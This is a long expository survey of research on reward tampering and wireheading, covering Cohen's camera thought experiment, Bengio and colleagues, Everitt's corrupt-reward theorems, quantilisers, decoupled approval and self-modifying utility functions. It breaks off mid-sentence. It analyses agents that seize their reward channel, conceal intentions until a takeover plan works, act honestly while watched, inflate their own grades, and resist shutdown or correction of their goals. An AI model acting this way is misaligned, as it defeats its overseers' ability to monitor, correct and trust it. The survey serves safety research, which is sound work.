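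His thought experiment assumes the designer has already solved the problem of specifying a goal. A magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that correctly reports how good the world is. A camera points at the box, a program reads the number from the image, and the agent receives it as a reward. Everything the agent has experienced so far fits both a *distal* model, in which the reward is the number on the box, and a *proximal* model, in which the reward is the number in the camera's image. An agent that believed the distal model would try to improve the world, while one that believed the proximal model would try to control the camera.

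In ordinary experience the camera is always pointed at the box, so both models predict the same reward and the agent can't tell which is right. To test them, it can hold a piece of paper with a 1 on it in front of the lens while the box shows 0.6. The distal model then predicts a reward of 0.6, and the proximal model predicts 1. The agent is bound to get 1, because its reward comes through the camera.

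A better specification does not solve this problem, because even a designer who supplied all the bits that Marklund and colleagues' theorem requires would still have to send the reward to the agent through some physical channel. Cohen therefore dislikes the term "specification gaming", which suggests that a designer could avoid the problem by thinking harder about the reward.

### Testing the assumptions

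Cohen's conclusion depends on six assumptions, and he accepts that some of them fail for some agents.

He assumes that an advanced agent forms hypotheses about where its reward comes from, at least as well as a person would. His example is an agent that plays a long series of unfamiliar video games, with 50 attempts at each. To do well, it has to work out in the first few attempts what earns points. AIXI meets this assumption because its prior includes every computable hypothesis. An agent with one narrow task may not need to form such hypotheses, since training can give it a fixed routine that works.

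The agent must also plan rationally under uncertainty, which includes seeking information when its expected benefit outweighs what the agent gives up to get it. AIXI does this too. Cohen has designed an agent that doesn't, so the assumption can be avoided, but he expects ordinary progress in reinforcement learning to produce agents that satisfy it.

Whether a test is worth its price depends on how plausible the proximal model is and on how much the test costs. Cohen assumes that the agent doesn't consider the distal model far more plausible from the outset, and that tests are cheap. To see how these two assumptions interact, suppose again that honest work earns 0.6 per step. A test takes one step and earns nothing. If the proximal model turns out to be right, the agent can get 1 at every later step at no further cost. Let $q$ be the probability it gives to the proximal model. Testing is then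 worth $\gamma(0.6 + 0.4q)$, which is more than 0.6 if

$$q > 1.5\left(\frac{1}{\gamma}-1\right)$$

With a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.99$, the agent runs the test if it gives the proximal model more than a 1.5 per cent chance of being correct. At $\gamma = 0.9999$, the threshold falls to 0.015 per cent. At 0.6 or less, the agent never runs the test. Cohen agrees that a sufficiently short-sighted agent would not behave in the way he fears.

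The proximal model can also be too far-fetched to test. For a chess program, the distal model "I get a reward for winning" is much simpler than a proximal model in which there is a planet Earth, with a computer on it that simulates a chess game and might be open to interference. Cohen expects such a program to take the distal model for granted. But an agent that works in the physical world has to understand cameras and computers anyway, so the proximal model adds little complexity.

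One of the interviewers suggested making the proximal model less plausible on purpose, by holding up pieces of paper during training and telling the agent that those rewards don't count. Cohen replied that this requires a signal, such as a button. The agent could then conclude that its reward is whatever the camera sees *unless* someone presses the button, which is only a slightly more complicated theory. He thinks that enough complications of this kind might stop an agent from considering the proximal model, and would like researchers to look into it.

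Under the universal prior, a little extra complexity in the proximal model seems to be enough to deter the agent from the one-step test above. If the two models would otherwise be equally likely, 13 extra bits are enough at $\gamma = 0.9999$, and 20 at $\gamma = 0.999999$. But this covers only a deliberate test in which the agent gives up a step of reward. The agent might learn the same thing without giving up any reward if a smudge on the lens made the camera misread the box.

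Cohen's last two assumptions are that some course of action would let the agent secure its reward against all interference, and that a sufficiently advanced agent would beat people in the resulting contest if it were possible to win. Whether it is possible depends on what the agent can do. A program that can only show text to one person in a sealed room may have no way to win. Better planning also may not make up for a bad starting position, since people control the electricity supply. Cohen agrees that taking over the world is very hard. If the agent can't do it, he thinks tampering would be a poor choice, because people would notice and shut the agent down.

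People could also use other AI systems as guards. Cohen argues that this would fail if the guards are also reward maximisers, because the most capable agent could offer to secure maximum reward for all of them, and they would have no reason to refuse. This argument seems incomplete, because a guard would also have to believe that the stronger agent would keep its promise after winning.

### Would an agent with full reward be harmless?

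An agent may still be dangerous after it has tampered with its reward. The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, an account of the 2022 paper for general readers, describes an agent that glues a photograph of a smiling person to its camera and becomes addicted to the result. Unlike a heroin addict, the agent can still think clearly, and it has future rewards to protect because someone could remove the photograph.

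Suppose the agent gets 1 at every step until it loses control of its reward, and nothing after that. If the risk of loss is $p$ per step, its normalised value is

$$\frac{1-\gamma}{1-\gamma(1-p)}$$

With $\gamma = 0.9999$, this gives:

| Risk of losing the reward, per step | Normalised value |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.09 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.50 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.91 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.99 |
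| 1 in 10,000,000 | 0.999 |

Cutting the risk from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000 makes the agent's future ten times as valuable. Further cuts add less and less value, but always some, and a pure reward maximiser has no other use for its resources. Cohen told the Hear This Idea podcast that such an agent would prepare for a comet strike if this made it even slightly more certain of its reward over the next million years. More energy can always make its reward a little more secure, so in his view the agent would compete with people for the energy they need to grow food.

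The table also suggests a limit to this argument, because fighting people is dangerous too. An agent whose future is already worth 0.999 can gain at most 0.001 from any further precaution, so it would reject a plan with a 1 per cent chance of losing everything. If people posed almost no threat, the agent might therefore leave them alone. Cohen similarly says that an agent almost certain of its reward has good reason to avoid untried actions, such as taking apart its own computer.

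But people would probably not leave the agent alone once it had seized its reward channel and stopped working for them. If their interference raised the risk to 1 in 10,000 per step, the agent's future would be worth 0.50. It would then prefer a plan to remove the threat permanently, even if the plan had a 49 per cent chance of failing and leaving it with no further reward.

Ring and Orseau reached a related conclusion with mortal agents, whose code is inside the environment, which can overwrite it. In their simplest case, the only possible replacement is a "simpleton" that always takes the same action and sets the delusion box to output 0. The original agent gets a reward of 1 for as long as its code survives, so maximising reward is the same as surviving. They argue this for an agent that already knows its environment and think it reasonable to expect the same of one that learns. The goal-seeking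 agent might look for a safe place before using the box, and could protect itself by hiding, negotiating or eliminating threats.

### The bear and the fish

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) extends the argument to general-purpose agents trained with the methods AI companies use. It compares such an agent to a bear cub whose trainer gives it fish for doing tricks. Once the cub has grown into a grizzly and understands its own strength, it can take the fish from the trainer's hands and no longer has a reason to do the tricks.

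An agent's reward, whether it comes from a person or a program, is a number stored in a computer's memory, and the training procedure adjusts the agent to make that number higher. The standard theory places this machinery outside the agent's environment, as in Hutter's picture of two separate computers. But a general-purpose agent may be able to affect the computer that stores its rewards. If it understands how its training works, it can see that all its past successes led to a high value in that memory location. It could then get the maximum reward at every step by writing to the location directly, even at steps where it would have failed the task.

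Bengio and colleagues call this the "uniquely *correct*" way for the agent to generalise from its training. They think it could do so without having tampered during training, when people are watching closely, because it could work out later that tampering would succeed. Calling this generalisation uniquely correct goes further than Cohen's thought experiment supports, since there the data fit both models until the agent runs a test. Bengio and colleagues note that a trained agent may keep pursuing reward after deployment even if no more rewards arrive, and in that case it would learn nothing from a test. If it knew enough about computers, it might still work out what had produced its past rewards. That would lead it to tamper only if it is motivated by reward, and some researchers deny that trained networks are.

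Bengio and colleagues also describe the assumptions behind the result as mild. That is true for a far-sighted agent that acts freely in the physical world, which is roughly what they say the leading companies are trying to build, but not for a chess program or an agent that plans only a few steps ahead.

The operators could notice the tampering and stop it, so the agent would also need to prevent them from switching it off. It would need a secure supply of electricity and spare parts too, which might mean controlling much of the economy. According to Bengio and colleagues, the agent would therefore hide its intentions until it had a workable plan.

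The robot with the ten-step rewiring job can sometimes do better by waiting to tamper. Suppose its discount factor is 0.999, and an attempt now has a 70 per cent chance of success, with permanent shutdown if it fails. Trying now is worth 0.69, compared with 0.6 for honest work. But if the chance of success would rise to 99 per cent after 100 more steps of honest work, waiting is worth 0.94. During those 100 steps, the robot behaves exactly as an honest robot would, so its operators can't tell the difference by watching it.

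## Can it learn the right goal from a corrupt reward signal?

An agent that wants as much reward as possible has a reason to seize control of the reward signal. If it instead wanted whatever its owner meant the reward to measure, and treated each reward only as evidence about that, it would gain nothing by rewiring its reward receiver. But it would still have to learn what the true reward is, and some of its evidence may be false.

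*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) studies this problem in a simplified setting. In one example, a house robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, which then gives the maximum reading. Sensor faults, reward misspecification and tampering can all produce a high observed reward where the true reward is low, so the paper treats them all as corrupt reward.

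### True reward and observed reward

Their model is a Markov decision process, the standard setting of reinforcement learning. The environment is always in one of a finite number of states, and the next state depends only on the current one and the agent's action. This is much simpler than AIXI's situation, because the agent always knows which state it is in. Each state $s$ has a true reward $r^*(s)$ between 0 and 1, which the agent never sees. It sees only

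$$\hat r(s) = C_s\big(r^*(s)\big)$$

where $C_s$ is the corruption function for that state. In an honest state, $C_s$ leaves the number unchanged. In the shower, it turns every number into 1.

Everitt and colleagues judge an agent by its regret, which is the true reward it misses compared with the best policy for its environment. If $G_t(\mu,\pi)$ is the total true reward that policy $\pi$ can expect in environment $\mu$ up to time $t$, then

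$$\text{Reg}(\mu,\pi,t)=\max_{\pi'}G_t(\mu,\pi')-G_t(\mu,\pi)$$

If a robot stands forever in a shower that gives no true reward, when it could have earned a true reward of 1 per step elsewhere, its regret is 1 per step. The agent doesn't know which environment it is in, so Everitt and colleagues consider its worst-case regret across all the environments it might face.

### If any state may be corrupt

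"Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel" proves a no-free-lunch theorem. If every true reward function and every corruption function is possible, the worst-case regret of any policy is at least half that of the worst policy.

The proof pairs each environment with a mirror image, in which a state with true reward $x$ has true reward $1-x$ instead. The corruption functions compensate so that the agent observes the same rewards in both. The agent can't tell the two apart, so it behaves the same way in both. If its true reward averages $g$ per step in the original, it averages $1-g$ in the mirror image.

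Let $M$ and $m$ be the most and the least that any policy could earn per step in the original environment. The agent's regret there is $M-g$. In the mirror image the best policy earns $1-m$, so the agent's regret is $(1-m)-(1-g)=g-m$. The two regrets add up to $M-m$, so at least one is half of that or more. $M-m$ is also the regret of the worst policy in the original environment, so choosing the environment where $M-m$ is largest gives the theorem.

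The robot gets the same readings whether the shower is worthless and baking cakes is valuable, or the other way round. If it spends half its time on each, its regret is 0.5 either way, and no other split lowers the worst-case regret.

The problem is worse with more states than the factor of one half suggests. Suppose the robot can move freely among 100 states. Under any policy, it spends at most 1 per cent of its time in the state it visits least, and that state could be the only one with any true reward. Its worst-case regret is therefore at least 0.99 per step, compared with 1 for the worst policy. Visiting all the states equally often achieves 0.99, so the best strategy by this measure is to ignore the reward signal.

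### Why a limit on corruption is not enough

Everitt and colleagues next assume that at most $q$ states are corrupt. Designers may also be able to guarantee that some states are safe, such as those where the robot is back in the laboratory. Everitt and colleagues don't assume that the observed reward is always close to the true one, because this is false in all their examples.

They also make the environment easy. There are no traps, and the agent can stay in any state. High rewards are also common. For any $\delta$ between 0 and 1, at most a fraction $\delta$ of the risky states have a reward below $\delta$, so at least half have a reward of 0.5 or more.

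Even so, two natural agent designs can fail almost completely. One maximises observed reward. The other maximises expected true reward and uses observed reward only as evidence of it. With 100 risky states, of which at most two are corrupt, both can have a regret of 0.99 per step.

The first agent fails if the state with the highest observed reward is corrupt. The second visits every state and settles on the one that seems best given its prior. But it could observe the same rewards in an environment where that state has the lowest true reward, 0.01, and the state that looked worst has a true reward of 1. Only two states need to be corrupt for this to happen, so the limit on corruption doesn't rule it out, and further visits wouldn't reveal the mistake.

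The result seems more damaging for the first agent. It maximises observed reward, so a fault that inflates the reward attracts it, and it ends up in the shower even without bad luck. The second agent fails only if the corruption happens to affect the state it prefers. If two of the 100 states were corrupt at random, the chance of that would be about 2 per cent.

The agent can also do better if it knows how its sensors fail. Suppose it knows that a corrupt state is worth nothing and always shows 1. If it sees two states showing 1 and knows that one of them is corrupt, each is worth 0.5 on average, so it will choose a state that shows 0.9, which can't be corrupt. The theorem applies when the agent has no such knowledge.

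### Checking one state from another

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the robot can learn the reward for standing in the shower only by standing there, where its sensor is broken. Decoupled feedback removes this restriction. In each state, the robot receives a report about the reward of a randomly chosen state, which may be a different one, so it can get evidence about the shower while it is in the kitchen.

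An agent faces two states, each with a true reward of 0 or 1, and knows that at most one state is corrupt. In both states, it is told that the first is worth 0 and the second 1. If either value were false, both states would have to be corrupt, so both values must be true. An ordinary agent would see only the reward of the state it is in, 0 in the first and 1 in the second. It could rule out only the possibility that both readings are wrong, which leaves three others.

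Everitt and colleagues prove that an agent can learn the true reward of every state in a finite expected time if, for each state, at least one of two conditions holds:

- The agent can observe the state's reward from a safe state.
- The agent can observe it from more than $2q$ states.

The second condition works by majority vote. If up to three states are corrupt, seven observers are enough, because at least four will be uncorrupted and agree. The average regret of an agent that maximises expected true reward then shrinks to zero.

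The guaranteed learning time is finite but can be enormous. In the proof, the agent moves at random until it has seen every combination of its own state and a reported state. With 100 states, four actions and an average of at most ten steps between any two states, the bound is about $4\times10^{19}$ steps. An agent that explored systematically should need far fewer.

A more serious limitation is the assumption that the accuracy of a report depends only on where the agent receives it. This is reasonable for a broken sensor. But if a supervisor always overrates kitchens that look clean from the doorway, the robot will receive the same wrong rating in every room, and the majority vote will be wrong too. Decoupled feedback therefore does little against a consistently misspecified reward.

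### Choosing at random among good states

If the agent can't check its rewards, it can still avoid relying too heavily on the highest one. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed quantilisers for cases where a goal leaves something out. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives her example of an agent that tries to make money on the stock market without caring whether it causes a crash. If a quantiliser picks at random from the top tenth of its usual options, no option becomes more than ten times as likely as before. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to taking an apple from a large heap that contains one rotten apple. A random choice is very likely safe, but optimising as hard as possible might leave only bad apples to choose from.

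The simple quantiliser that Everitt and colleagues analyse visits every state, lists those with an observed reward of at least $\delta$, picks one of them at random and stays there. With 100 states, one of them corrupt, and a threshold of $\delta=0.9$, at least ten states reach the threshold because high rewards are plentiful. In the worst case, one of the ten is corrupt and has a true reward of 0. The agent therefore has at least a 90 per cent chance of earning 0.9 or more, so its average reward is at least 0.81 and its regret is at most 0.19.

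A higher threshold increases the reward from an honest state but leaves fewer states to choose from, so the corrupt one becomes more likely. At $\delta=0.95$, five states may remain, and the guaranteed average falls to 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76. The best threshold for $q$ corrupt states out of $n$ is $\delta=1-\sqrt{q/n}$, and the average regret is then at most

$$1-\Big(1-\sqrt{q/n}\Big)^2$$

With two corrupt states in 100, the bound is 0.26, compared with 0.99 for the two agents that failed. With ten, it is 0.53.

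These are averages, and in the example with one corrupt state, the quantiliser may have a 10 per cent chance of choosing that state and staying there for good. That risk may be acceptable if the corrupt state is a shower, but not if it is a catastrophe.

The quantiliser also has to randomise over states rather than actions. Suppose one action leads to an uncorrupted state with a true reward of almost 1, while 99 actions lead to a corrupt state where the observed reward is 1 but the true reward is 0. An agent that adds randomness to its actions will nearly always end up in the corrupt state. A quantiliser that picks randomly between the two states has an even chance of ending up in the uncorrupted one.

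In most real tasks, an agent can't earn its reward by staying in one place. Everitt and colleagues therefore define a general quantiliser, which picks among policies that draw their reward from separate groups of states. If even the best policies spend nine-tenths of their time travelling between rewards, their average reward is at most 0.1, so the threshold can't exceed 0.1 and the regret bound is at least 0.9. The agent may still do well in practice, but the theorem gives little assurance that it will.

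The general quantiliser is also impractical because it first has to estimate the value of every fixed policy. A grid of 25 tiles with five possible moves on each has about $3\times10^{17}$ fixed deterministic policies.

### The gridworld experiments

Everitt and colleagues tested the simpler quantiliser on a small grid with one corrupt tile, which had an observed reward of 1 but a true reward of 0. The grid also had one, two or four goal tiles with a true reward of 0.9, and empty tiles with a reward of 0.1. They compared the quantiliser with Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action in each state, and with a softmax version, which takes actions more often the higher their estimated value. They ran each agent 100 times, with a million steps per run. The table gives the average observed reward, followed by the average true reward.

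| Agent | 1 goal tile | 2 goal tiles | 4 goal tiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.92 / 0.01 | 0.92 / 0.03 | 0.92 / 0.01 |
| Softmax Q-learning | 0.67 / 0.03 | 0.67 / 0.07 | 0.66 / 0.11 |
| Quantiliser, $\delta=0.2$ | 0.84 / 0.38 | 0.93 / 0.59 | 0.92 / 0.74 |
| Quantiliser, $\delta=0.5$ | 0.94 / 0.13 | 0.93 / 0.62 | 0.93 / 0.67 |
| Quantiliser, $\delta=0.8$ | 0.98 / 0.05 | 0.94 / 0.50 | 0.92 / 0.77 |

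Q-learning got stuck on the corrupt tile. With two or four goal tiles, the quantiliser's observed reward was similar to Q-learning's, but its true reward was far higher. Its results varied widely between runs, as expected of an agent that settles on a tile worth either 0.9 or nothing.

With one goal tile, all three thresholds allow the same two tiles, the goal and the corrupt one, so an even choice between them would give a true reward of 0.45. The quantiliser got only 0.13 at $\delta=0.5$ and 0.05 at $\delta=0.8$. Everitt and colleagues don't explain the shortfall, but the quantiliser can't have been choosing evenly. With two and four goal tiles, an even choice would give 0.60 and 0.72, which is close to what they found. The experiment therefore supports quantilisation where good states outnumber corrupt ones, but provides little evidence about the case where they don't.

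### Where the reports could come from

Everitt and colleagues consider three sources of decoupled feedback. An agent could watch a person act and infer what that person wants, as in cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. It could learn human values from stories, which can describe any situation, wherever the agent is. Or a supervisor could carefully evaluate selected situations while the agent is in the laboratory.

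They think stories and laboratory evaluations can realistically satisfy their conditions. Watching people is less reliable, because a person's action mainly provides evidence about states reachable from the present one. In their counterexample, the agent misreads a person's actions in one of two states. It can't tell whether the person wants to leave that state or is trying to stay and only partly succeeding. The other state provides no evidence about this, so the agent assumes its senses are working and stays in the wrong state forever.

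Recent work on false rewards often makes a milder assumption. *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-Learning with Near-Optimal Rates* (2025) lets an adversary replace reward samples, but only ones selected at random. *Robust Asynchronous Q-Learning under Reward and State Corruption via Batching* (2026) extends this to false information about the next state. Everitt and colleagues left open what happens when an agent may be wrong about its own state, and the 2026 paper addresses the case where the errors are random.

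Random errors are easier to handle because the agent can revisit a state and take the median reading. If a state is worth 0.2 and one reading in ten is a false 1, the average reading is 0.28, but the median is still 0.2. The reading in the shower is 1 every time, so repeated visits don't help.

The same difference matters when developers train language models with a verifier, a program that checks answers. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) analyses a rule that reverses all the scores in a group of answers with probability $p$. If tests determine all the scores, the average training signal is multiplied by $1-2p$. When $p$ is 0.2, the signal is 60 per cent as strong but still points in the right direction. According to the paper, this does not hold for faulty verifiers in general. Training will reward a trick that fools the verifier every time.

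*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) deals with a case closer to the shower. Developers can have a language model write $N$ answers and use a second model, the reward model, to select the one with the highest score. This is risky if the reward model is accurate only for typical answers. Suppose that, on average, one answer in 1,000 wrongly gets the top score. The highest-scoring of 1,000 answers is then wrongly scored about 63 per cent of the time. Picking at random from the top 100 would reduce this to about 1 per cent. The paper instead proposes lowering the scores of atypical answers.

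### Could a capable agent corrupt the reports too?

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) tested a form of decoupling on agents that could interfere with their feedback. At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from the same policy. It carries out one and asks a supervisor to rate the other. The rating takes long-term consequences into account, so the agent only has to maximise the next rating.

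Suppose the supervisor rates picking apples at 1 and pressing a certain button at 0, but pressing the button adds 10 to whatever rating the agent receives. An agent that receives ratings for what it has just done learns to press the button. If a decoupled agent presses it 30 per cent of the time, the ratings of both actions rise by 3 on average, so picking apples is still rated 1 higher and the agent learns to prefer it.

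In the experiments, the agent collected apples in a three-dimensional simulation. The distance between two blocks encoded its feedback, and it could tamper with that feedback by pushing the blocks. An ordinary reinforcement learner tampered in 78 per cent of episodes and had an average true return of 1.0. An agent trained on ratings of its own actions tampered in 18 per cent and had a return of 13.4. With decoupling, these figures were 6 per cent and 13.7. An agent trained on rewards it couldn't influence also disturbed the blocks in 6 per cent of episodes, presumably by accident.

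Most of the improvement therefore came from the ratings, and decoupling removed the remaining tampering. But the supervisor was a neural network that Uesato and colleagues had trained on the true rewards, so the agent was learning from feedback that already reflected the right goal. Penalising tampering worked much worse. An agent with a tampering detector learned to move the blocks a little at a time and tampered in 84 per cent of episodes.

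Uesato and colleagues' proof assumes that tampering raises the ratings of all actions equally. This assumption fails for actions that raise only their own ratings, such as when a robot flatters its supervisor into approving of flattery. They consider the assumption too strong for many real situations.

A more general difficulty is that an agent able to tamper can create corrupt states. Everitt and colleagues assume that the corruption function is fixed and leave open what happens if the agent can change it. Their model can include this possibility by treating "in the kitchen with a working receiver" and "in the kitchen with a rewired receiver" as separate states. At least half of all states are then corrupt. No state can have enough observers for a reliable majority vote, and the quantiliser's regret bound rises to at least 0.91. A safe state can still help, because the robot could learn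 in the laboratory, before it has rewired anything, that rewired states are worthless.

Whether an agent can learn the right goal from a corrupt reward signal depends on the laboratory staying safe. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent that receives wireless updates from its manufacturer and works out how to write its own. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) studied two small language models on three tasks. When the models' own grades determined their rewards, inflating the grades earned more reward than honest work. The models inflated their grades only when this was rewarded, but the paper warns that more capable models might also inflate grades that don't affect their reward, for example to influence whether developers deploy them.

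Everitt and Hutter (2018), in *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, consider an agent whose rewards come from a reward predictor, a program that learns from human feedback what to reward. With decoupled data, the predictor can learn in advance that switching off the cameras is bad. It can also withhold a high reward from a situation that looks good until data from a trusted situation confirm that it is good. They still doubt that decoupled data will always be enough, because the agent could feed the predictor false data for long enough to change the rewards it gives. The predictor would penalise this at first, but the eventual gain might outweigh the penalty.

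The agent faces the same trade-off as the robot that gave up ten steps of reward to rewire its receiver. With the same rewards and a discount factor of 0.99, deceiving the predictor increases the agent's total discounted reward if it takes 50 steps or fewer. Designers could make the predictor learn more slowly, so that misleading it takes longer. But the predictor would then also respond more slowly to people's truthful reports that the agent has found a new way to fool it.

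## Does a different objective remove the incentive to tamper?

An agent that deceives its reward predictor still tries to maximize reward. Designers can instead give it an objective that it can't satisfy by altering a signal. One candidate is a utility function, a rule by which the agent itself scores histories or states of the world. A utility function is not enough by itself. Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent has one but still uses the delusion box, because its function scores only what the agent observes.

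### Utility functions in place of reward

In 2011, Daniel Dewey proposed agents that learn what to value. As LessWrong's *Value learning* describes the method, the agent considers many possible utility functions and gives each a probability based on its history. It then picks the action $a$ with the highest value of

$$\sum_h P(h\mid a)\sum_U P(U\mid h)\,U(h)$$

where $h$ runs over the histories that might follow and $U$ over the possible utility functions. The agent scores each future using the beliefs about utility that it would hold in that future.

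*Value learners & wireheading* illustrates the rule with a drone that can bring you a sandwich at home or at work. The drone thinks you are equally likely to want either, and it always gets through to your workplace but reaches your home only half the time. Flying straight to your workplace has an expected value of 0.5. If it asks you first, it expects 1 when you say work and 0.5 when you say home, which averages 0.75, so it has a reason to find out what you want. But if it could forge a message from you saying "work", and would then believe the message, it would expect 1.

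Whether the drone benefits from the forgery depends on $P(U\mid h)$, the rule for what counts as evidence, which the designer has to supply. A history includes the drone's own actions, so the rule can ignore messages that the drone wrote itself, but the designer would have to anticipate this forgery and every other one. According to LessWrong, Dewey acknowledged that his method left many questions open.

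Hibbard responded to the delusion box by making the agent compute utility in two steps. The agent first learns a model of its environment from its actions and observations, then calculates utility from the state of that model. He compares this to how he cares about his dogs. He can't see or hear them, but he believes they are resting in the kitchen, and he judges their happiness from that belief. A film of happy dogs would not change his judgement, because he knows it is not evidence about his kitchen.

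In one of his two worked examples, the agent can observe a switch that keeps its position for four steps and then moves to a random one. The agent gets a utility of 1 whenever it correctly predicts the next position. If it watches the switch, it is right on three steps out of four and guesses on the other, for an average of 0.875. If it keeps a delusion box running, it can only guess and averages 0.5.

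The agent therefore has only a fairly weak reason to look at the switch. One look in each four-step cycle gives it all the information it can use, so it could run the box for the other three steps without losing any utility. Hibbard notes that in a deterministic environment, an agent with an accurate model places no value on further observations. His design removes the gain from self-delusion, but self-delusion does not always lower the agent's utility. He also supports the design with examples rather than a proof for a broad class of agents.

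The designer has to write the utility function before the agent has learned its model, so the function must describe things the agent may later find in that model. One of Hibbard's examples is a utility of 1 when John Smith is healthy and 0 otherwise. The agent has to recognise John Smith and his health in its model, and it may find no match. Hibbard accepts that his approach won't work in arbitrary environments. AIXI doesn't need such a description, because its reward comes from outside.

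A utility function over states of the world can even encourage tampering. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) gives the example of a function that scores each state by the reward sensor's reading. The sensor is part of the world, so this is a valid utility function over states, and an agent that maximises it will tamper with the sensor. The designer has to choose a function that ignores the sensor, which may be difficult if the agent's model is a neural network that nobody can interpret.

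### Changing the people who judge

If the utility function refers to what people value, the agent can also raise its score by changing the people. *Self-Modeling Agents and Reward Generator Corruption* (Hibbard, 2015) considers an agent that uses its world model to simulate how people would rate a course of events. The designer has to decide which people the agent simulates. If it always simulates people as they are at each moment, it gains by making them easier to please. If it judges the whole future by people as they are today, but its design tells it to switch to the people of the next day when that day comes, it has a reason to remove that instruction.

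Hibbard's solution is to rate the same events twice, once by people as they were before an action and once by people as they are afterwards. If the second rating is higher, the action gets a value of 0. Suppose a robot persuades its owner that clutter is charming. The owner would have rated the following month at 0.4 before being persuaded, but rates it at 0.9 afterwards. The 0.5 increase comes entirely from the change in the owner, so the action gets a value of 0.

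He offers three versions of the condition. The strictest forbids a rise at any later time, another forbids a rise on average, and the third gives more weight to later times. The strictest version would forbid an action that raised the rating by 0.1 at one time and lowered it by 0.3 at another, but the version based on the average would allow it.

All three seem too crude to separate manipulation from help. Successful treatment for depression would probably make people rate many things more highly, and the agent would then get no value for providing it. The agent also calculates the values of its past actions and trains a model on them to predict the values of new ones, so it might not recognise a new form of manipulation. Hibbard finds it hard to imagine a proof that it would recognise one, and suggests estimating the probability instead.

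### Would an agent rewrite its own goal?

An agent that can change its own program might replace its utility function with one that is easier to satisfy. In *Universal agents and utility functions*, Heinisch raises this problem for a version of AIXI with a utility function. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) analyse it by giving each action two parts, an ordinary action in the world and a choice of the utility function to use from the next step on. They assume that the agent can make any modification at any time and knows what each modification will do.

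They compare three agents:

- A *hedonistic* agent scores each future moment by the utility function it will have at that moment.
- An *ignorant* agent scores the future by its present function, but plans as if modifying itself would have no effect on its later actions.
- A *realistic* agent scores the future by its present function and correctly predicts what its modified self would do.

Their example is an agent that plays chess through a text interface. A bug lets it replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. Suppose it earns an average of 0.6 per step by playing well and 0.1 by playing carelessly, and that its discount factor is 0.9. It can play well during the step in which it uses the bug, but has no reason to do so afterwards. In normalised units, the agents calculate these values:

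| Agent | Keep the goal | Rewrite the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Ignorant | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Realistic | 0.60 | 0.15 |

The hedonistic agent rewrites its goal, because no other plan can be worth more than 1. Everitt and colleagues warn that it might then care only about surviving, so that nobody can change the function back. The ignorant agent sees no difference between the options and could damage itself by accident. The realistic agent leaves the bug alone, because it expects that rewriting its goal would lead to one step of good play and careless play from then on, which is worth 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.15 by its present function.

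Everitt and colleagues prove that a realistic agent only ever makes harmless modifications. Suppose the agent's best choice by its original utility function included a successor that would act worse than the original policy after some possible next observation. Keeping the original policy would be strictly better after that observation and at least as good after every other. Because the agent gives every possible observation a positive probability, keeping the original policy would have a higher expected utility, which contradicts the assumption that the agent made the best choice. Any successor must therefore also act optimally by the original function, and the same reasoning applies to the successor's successor.

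The agent can still rewrite its code to run faster, as long as it behaves equally well. The theorem covers only situations the agent reaches, and it assumes that neither the agent's beliefs nor its utility function depends on the modifications themselves. Hibbard had already proved that an agent won't change its utility function if it modifies itself only for a strict improvement. Everitt and colleagues point out that this is also true of ignorant agents. Their theorem is stronger because it holds however the agent chooses between equally good options.

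The proof requires perfect rationality, and Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020) show in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* that the guarantee fails without it. Suppose each rewrite has a 1 per cent chance of damaging the agent's goal without the agent noticing. After 100 rewrites, the chance of at least one such error is 63 per cent. After an error, the agent would protect the damaged goal as carefully as it had protected the original.

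If the designer made a mistake in the utility function, the realistic agent will resist having it corrected, because a corrected agent would score worse by the mistaken function. For the same reason, an agent whose utility function changes as it learns may remove its own ability to learn, and one that is supposed to explore may stop exploring.

### Reward as evidence

The realistic chess agent won't rewrite its utility function, but it might still alter the program that reports who won, which would give the unchanged function false information. Everitt and Hutter's *value reinforcement learning* addresses this problem. The agent tries to maximise an unknown true utility function and treats its reward as evidence about that function.

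The agent has two sets of beliefs. $B(r\mid s)$ is the probability of receiving reward $r$ in state $s$, including the effect of any tampering. $C(u)$ is the probability that $u$ is the true utility function. If nobody has tampered, the reward in state $s$ should equal $u(s)$, so $C$ also gives a probability for each reward. This probability, $C(r\mid s)$, is the total probability of all utility functions with $u(s) = r$.

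Treating reward as evidence doesn't remove the incentive to tamper if the agent assumes that every reward is accurate. When it receives reward $r$ in state $s$, it rules out every utility function that gives $s$ a different value. It then believes that $s$ is worth exactly $r$, so it ranks its actions as an ordinary reward maximiser does.

In Everitt and Hutter's example, a chess agent can either reach a neutral position or lose. It assigns probability 2/3 to a utility function that values a loss at −1, and 1/3 to one that values a loss at +1. Both value the neutral position at 0. The expected value of a loss is therefore −1/3, so the agent should prefer the neutral position. But it can also lose on purpose and rig its sensor to show +1. It would then conclude that losing is good, so it gives this plan a value of 1.

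To prevent this, Everitt and Hutter allow an action only if the two sets of beliefs assign the same probability to each reward in every state the action might lead to. After a loss with a rigged sensor, $B$ predicts a reward of +1 with certainty, while $C$ gives it a probability of only 1/3. The rule therefore forbids the plan, and the designer doesn't have to list the ways of rigging a sensor.

The proof that this removes the gain from tampering takes one line. If an action satisfies the rule, $B$ and $C$ are interchangeable, and averaging the agent's later beliefs over the rewards it might receive gives back its present beliefs:

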